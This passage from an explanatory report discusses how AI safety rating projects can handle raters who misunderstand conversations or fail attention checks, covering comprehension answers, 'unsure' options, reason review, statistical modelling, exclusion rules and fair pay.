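Zhang and colleagues responded by recruiting a second wave of people from underrepresented groups. They also selected a subset of 2,215 raters with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity. It excludes 1,388 people, about four times as many as the quality checks removed, but their ratings remain in the full collection. The researchers couldn't balance the subset by education, and they warn against treating it as fully representative.

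### The unused comprehension answers

Neither the agreement scores nor these checks show whether a rater understood a particular conversation. The DICES raters' own answers about comprehensibility might help, but no published analysis seems to have linked them to the safety labels.

To help show what agreement filters detect, a researcher could calculate each rater's kappa twice, first using every conversation and then using only those the rater said they understood. If low-scoring raters' kappas rose much more than others' in the second calculation, misunderstanding would probably explain part of their disagreement. If their kappas stayed low, the cause would more likely be carelessness, different opinions, or misreadings the raters hadn't noticed.

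## What can be done instead of discarding?

A project can prevent some misunderstandings before rating starts, ask about others while people work, and handle what remains in the analysis.

### Before rating starts

The simplest change is to give raters less to read. Rettig and Blom found that pass rates fell as the text grew longer, and they recommend shortening questions rather than removing inattentive people. A safety policy is harder to shorten, because a brief one leaves more cases undecided. One of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed struggled with this tradeoff between complete and readable guidelines.

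A project can keep the guidelines short by explaining a term only where it comes up. For example, a note beside the toothache conversation could give the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours. This would help a rater apply a policy on doses, but it would make the label less useful for learning how the public reacts, since the public won't see the note.

Raters disagree even when they can see the relevant rule. *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark covering 13 language settings, showed ten people per item the text, its risk category and the rule, and asked them whether the text broke the rule. For chatbot responses written to be borderline, 72.6% of individual answers matched the benchmark's label. An AI model produced those labels, so some mismatches may be the model's mistakes.

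Training with feedback should help raters apply a policy, and Harvey and colleagues list it as a remedy when raters fail to follow instructions. But it also teaches raters to judge as the trainers do, which is a drawback if the project is meant to find out what untrained people think.

Matching raters to the language of the conversation has fewer side effects. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, uses three bilingual raters who have lived in the place concerned. They judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so a rater can object to a rude reply without calling it unsafe.

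Such raters can be hard to find. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a project on everyday knowledge in different cultures, used a 30-question qualifying test and recruited speakers of Japanese, French and Australian English through Prolific. For languages with few native speakers on the platform, the leads for each language recruited raters directly. Direct recruitment makes false identities less likely, but the raters may know each other and think alike. Matching raters by language is also too coarse for dialects, since a native English speaker may not know African American English.

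### Asking people to be careful

Some researchers ask people to promise to work carefully. *Respondent commitment* traces the idea to Charles Cannell, who used it in face-to-face interviews in the 1970s and 1980s.

*Are You For Real* (Geisen, 2023) reports results for a commitment request in the same experiment as the "Purple" and vegetable checks. Among the 612 people who passed the request, 16.3% showed at least one other sign of poor quality, compared with 21.6% of the 690 people who had no check. But the first figure leaves out the 34 people who failed the request, 65% of whom showed such a sign. Including them raises the rate to about 18.9%, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap. The request looks more effective against more serious problems, since about 6.7% of the people who received it, including those who failed, showed at least two signs, compared with 11.0% of those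 who had no check.

In a later experiment, Olbrich, Sakshaug and Lewandowski (2024) asked people at the start of a survey to commit to high-quality answers. The pledge had no effect on the study's measures of data quality. The paper, *Evaluating methods to prevent and detect inattentive respondents in web surveys*, appeared in *Sociological Methods & Research* in 2025.

In a comparison of two attention checks, telling people to leave an item blank flagged 16.8 percentage points more of them than telling them to select a particular answer. Someone who clicks an answer to every item will sometimes pick the requested one by luck, but will always fail an instruction to leave the item blank. Olbrich's dissertation concludes that large shares of people probably pass these checks by chance. Some of the extra people flagged may still be careful but used to answering every item.

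Reminders in the middle of a survey have done no better than the pledge. When Blatte and Schaffner asked people whether they had really meant to support both raising and cutting police spending, 33% later contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35% of those who weren't asked. The people who were asked didn't slow down on later pages either. With only several hundred people in each group, the experiment could have missed an improvement of a few points, but a large one is unlikely.

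Blatte and Schaffner contrast this with a 2015 study by Clifford and Jerit, in which three of four warnings at the start of a survey improved performance on instructional manipulation checks. The warnings may only have made people look harder for tricks. Asking for careful work takes little effort, but the evidence is too weak for a project to rely on it.

### Letting raters say they are lost

Raters who don't understand a conversation need an answer other than "safe" or "unsafe". *Pluralis v0.1* reserves "Unsure" for responses that a rater can't assess at all, and requires a written reason. The reviewer instructions in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) include a separate "cannot assess" code, which doesn't mean the response is incorrect. Reviewers who can't read a response's language must abstain rather than guess. A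 different code marks unfinished work, so the analyst can distinguish a response that a reviewer tried and failed to judge from one that nobody has looked at.

If "Unsure" requires a sentence explaining why and "Safe" takes one click, a tired, confused rater will be tempted to click "Safe". A short menu of reasons, such as an unknown word, an unfamiliar topic or a conversation that makes no sense, would reduce the temptation. The project could also request a sentence for a random share of all labels, much as Community Alignment did, so that no label is always the easiest to give.

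The form could then offer raters a second reading. The question about police spending didn't make people more careful afterwards, but nearly half of those who saw it took back their answer, which suggests that asking again can correct a particular answer. If a project offers second readings only after "unsafe" labels, its results will shift towards "safe", so it should offer them for every conversation or for a random selection. It should also keep both answers, because a policy label should usually come from the second reading, while the first is closer to what a user would take from the reply.

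### Using reasons to find mistakes

Even a very brief reason can provide some evidence of misreading. In the hate-speech dataset that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines, raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. The researchers measured the overlap between pairs of raters by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.59 for pairs who disagreed about the label and 0.57 for pairs who agreed. The researchers see this as strong evidence that most of the disagreement didn't come from misreading.

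Highlighting is weaker evidence of what a rater understood than its proponents suggest. In the toothache conversation, a rater who thinks the man can take eight more tablets and a rater who objects to any advice about doses could both highlight "up to eight in a day". Highlights show which words a rater relied on, but raters can only explain what they thought those words meant by writing a sentence.

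Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used annotators' written reasons for their labels to separate mistakes from real disagreement. Four annotators read the same 500 pairs of statements and labelled whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They sometimes gave a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense. A label counted as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

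In one pair, the first statement said that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the second followed from the first, but later rejected their own reason for thinking so, as did everyone else. Two others chose "neither" because the first statement gives no maximum, and they stood by it. The fourth saw a contradiction but later changed their mind, even though two of the other three accepted the fourth's reason. Under the rule, the first and fourth annotators' labels are errors.

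The annotators stood by 89% of their reasons. The rule removed 129 of the 878 different labels the pairs had received. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, but the pairs still had an average of 1.5 accepted labels each, so the method didn't force everyone into a single answer.

Other people's judgements also helped to find the errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few of the other annotators had approved them, and 47 of the top 100 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random list of 100. Ranking the labels by how few of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them found 35 errors. GPT-4, which also had the written reasons, found 46.

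*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of these data, supports using annotators' own second thoughts to identify errors. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for others, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. A filter based on agreement would therefore penalise annotators for labels they still believed in. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, and it rests on only four annotators.

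### Would this work for safety labels?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect their method to work elsewhere but tried it only on this task, in English. The closest test on harmful content is *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments whose annotators reviewed their own disagreements and sorted them into errors, subjective differences, and cases where more than one answer was correct. At first, the annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had read the comment differently but recognised the other reading as valid.

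The method should suit the toothache conversation well. The rater who thought "up to eight" meant eight more would see someone else explain that eight a day is the limit on the packet, and might realise the mistake. The rater who opposes any advice about doses would probably keep their safety label. A comprehension check could catch the first rater's misreading but would not reveal the second rater's objection.

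Having raters read each other's reasons would work less well when they all share a misunderstanding. If none of them knows a dialect, they will approve each other's misreadings. A rater in the minority may also give up a sincere view after reading several opposing reasons, even anonymous ones.

Other raters' opinions are a particularly risky guide to which labels are mistakes when people disagree about values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health chatbots, found that experts disagreed because they worked from different professional frameworks. A majority who share one framework could reject a sound reason based on another. A safety project should therefore let raters decide whether their own labels were mistakes, as the VariErr rule does, and use other raters' objections only to choose which labels to recheck.

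The other obstacle is time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or nearly five minutes per pair across both rounds. The number of judgements also grows with the square of the number of raters. If each rater gives one reason, four raters must make 16 judgements per conversation, but the 123 raters recruited for DICES-350 would have to make 15,129. A project that size could ask raters to review their own reasons alongside a few from others, and only for disputed conversations.

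Replacing the raters with AI models would be cheaper but wouldn't remove the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the items in a widely used dataset, even when both came from the same family.

### Dropping ratings but keeping the rater

Carelessness often affects only part of a person's work. *When Does Attention Collapse* (2026) uses response times to separate people who are inattentive throughout a survey from those who start attentively and then lose focus. Blatte and Schaffner's data also suggest at least two kinds of careless respondent. People who contradicted themselves on both subjects finished the survey seven or eight minutes faster than people who contradicted themselves on only one. The latter group finished only two or three minutes faster than everyone else.

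Suppose a rater reads 250 conversations carefully, then ticks "safe" for the last 100 without reading them. Removing the rater throws away 250 good labels, and keeping everything leaves 100 bad ones. If checks spread through the job or a sudden change in speed show roughly where the rater stopped reading, the project can drop only the labels after that point. This won't favour one chatbot over another as long as each rater sees the conversations in a random order.

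Dropping a rating because the rater misunderstood that particular reply, by contrast, is post-treatment selection again, and it can make a chatbot that gives muddled replies look safer.

Ratings without a clear answer also need care. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) asked safety experts to check AI-written prompts in 11 languages, including whether each was harmful or benign as intended. They counted all 600 judgements, of which 78.2% endorsed the intended label, 7.5% were "unsure" and 3.0% were skipped. Leaving out the unsure and skipped judgements would have raised the endorsement rate to 87.3%.

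By contrast, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed on 182 of 183 responses, after excluding two uncertain ratings. The paper discloses the exclusion, and two ratings hardly affect the figure. When uncertain ratings make up as much as 10% of the total, a project should publish the count for each answer option, so that readers can calculate the rate with or without them.

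### Reporting by attention and estimating small groups

A project can also report its results with and without the raters who failed checks, and by the number of checks passed, as Kane, Velez and Barabas suggest. Suppose 12% of the raters who failed every check call a reply unsafe, compared with 19% of those who passed some and 20% of those who passed all. Excluding the first group would be easy to defend. If the figures were 35%, 24% and 20%, excluding raters based on the checks might remove people who object to the reply, and reporting only the filtered figure of 20% would hide their objections.

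Reweighting can restore a group's share of the pool, but if only eight members remain, their average is uncertain however much the project counts it. A multilevel model estimates each group's rate partly from its own raters and partly from everyone else's. In its simplest form,

estimate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of raters in the group, σ² measures how much individual answers vary, and τ² measures how much the groups' true rates vary. Suppose five of the eight remaining members (62.5%) call a reply unsafe, compared with 30% of all raters. If groups typically differ from the overall rate by about 10 percentage points, τ² is 0.01. For a yes-or-no answer with a 30% rate, σ² is about 0.21. The weight w is then 0.28, and the group's estimated rate is 39%. With 80 members and the same 62.5%, w would be 0.79 and the estimate 56%.

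Borrowing from other groups in this way reduces the average error across many groups. But it is least accurate for a small group whose views really are unusual, which may be the group whose views the project was meant to collect. Having the same people rate more conversations doesn't solve this, because eight people who rate 350 conversations each provide 2,800 labels but only eight people's attitudes.

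Chew and colleagues used models with separate terms for the item and the person labelling it. Adding a term for the rater's group would let a safety project estimate group rates while allowing for unusually strict raters. The model still couldn't recover opinions that a filter had already removed.

### Modelling each rater

Another approach is to train a classifier that predicts how each rater would label a text. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) did this with 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech. Most of the model was the same for every rater and turned a post into a list of numbers. A separate final layer for each rater then turned those numbers into a predicted label. The model could then take a majority vote of its 18 predictions.

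This approach predicted the real majority label slightly better than a model trained only on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 compared with 57.3. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of flagged posts that were hateful with the share of hateful posts that were flagged. The spread of this approach's predictions also indicated more accurately where people disagreed, so a company could use it to choose posts for human review.

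Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn against weighting raters to better predict the majority label. Doing so would be most likely to reduce the influence of predictions for raters who often disagree with the majority, and minority views could then count even less than under an ordinary majority vote.

Separate layers also need many labels from each person. In a second dataset with 82 raters, the method beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. That rose to four of six after the researchers discarded the 29 raters with 1,000 or fewer labels each. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) presents a model for raters with fewer labels. It uses one final layer for everyone and learns a short numerical profile of each rater, which it adds to the representation of the text. In predicting individual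 labels for offensive tweets, it scored 69.7, compared with 61.9 for separate layers and 66.8 for a model that did not distinguish between raters.

None of these models can distinguish a rater's perspective from a careless habit. A rater who always ticks "safe" is the easiest to predict. A project that models raters separately therefore still has to decide whose labels to count, but it can compare several options without collecting new labels.

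### Matching the treatment to the reason

Harvey and colleagues match remedies to the sources of bad labels. The table likewise matches remedies to the reasons a rater might fail a check or seem not to have understood, and to what the label is meant to estimate.

| Reason | Treatment | Target quantity it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Careless throughout, AI-written answers or a false identity | Exclude the rater and keep a flagged copy of the labels | Any |
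| Attention lapsed partway | Drop the ratings after the lapse | Any |
| Badly worded check, or refusal to follow it | Keep the labels and fix the check | Any |
| Unclear rating instructions | Rewrite them and collect new labels | Any, but especially policy violations |
| Unfamiliar dialect or topic | Add context or use raters who know it | Policy violations, or a community's own view |
| A misreading that the public would share | Keep the label | Share of the public who find the reply unsafe |
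| The same misreading | Offer a second reading or ask an expert | Policy violations |
| A reply that few people can follow | Report confusion as a separate result | Effect on readers |
| Different values | Keep the label and report the disagreement | Share of a population who find the reply unsafe |
| A different standard from the policy's | Train the rater on the policy | Policy violations |

A project team often won't know why a rater misunderstood the conversation, especially if they never asked. In that case, keeping the label and flagging it is safer than deleting it, because an analyst can still remove the label later.

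### Rules, records and pay

If researchers choose an exclusion rule after seeing the results, they can bias the outcome, even without meaning to. Removing 12 Republicans from the toxicity ratings reversed a finding about their party, and either version would have looked reasonable in a published paper. Before collecting labels, researchers should write down which signals they will use, how many failures lead to exclusion, whether they will drop ratings or raters, and how they will count "unsure". If the rule turns out to be flawed, for example because a line break makes careful people on phones fail, they can change it as long as they report the results under both rules.

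Other researchers can examine these choices only if the removed labels are kept, and some of the teams whose datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered had lost theirs. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues ask data providers to release each person's labels, anonymously and with consent, instead of only the majority label. A release should also include the removed ratings, with a flag for each check the rater failed. It should limit detail about raters to protect their privacy, because in a pool of 18, a few facts about someone's background may be enough to identify who judged certain posts hateful.

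Researchers can exclude a rater's labels and still pay the rater. Harvey and colleagues call it an objectionable labour practice to deny raters pay by rejecting their work for low agreement. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, argue that researchers, not the platform, are responsible for good data.

Refusing to pay raters who fail a check is especially hard to justify because careful raters sometimes fail too. In the earlier example of 1,000 raters, 80 careless people and 90 careful ones failed a single check. *BabelSafe* paid $12 an hour, so a twelve-hour job at that rate pays $144. Refusing to pay everyone who failed would cost the 90 careful raters $12,960 in all, while paying all 170 would cost the project $24,480. The project could reduce that bill by putting checks early in the job and paying people who fail only for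 the time they have worked.

A fair platform rule would require projects to announce the grounds for refusing payment, to have more evidence than one failed check before refusing, and to let raters appeal. It would also protect the pay of raters who honestly answer "I did not understand", because raters who lose money for that answer will guess instead.

Rejected work can also affect a rater's future jobs. *BabelSafe*, like many projects, accepts only people with high approval rates, which fall when a manager rejects their work. A careful rater who fails one badly worded check may therefore not qualify for the next project.
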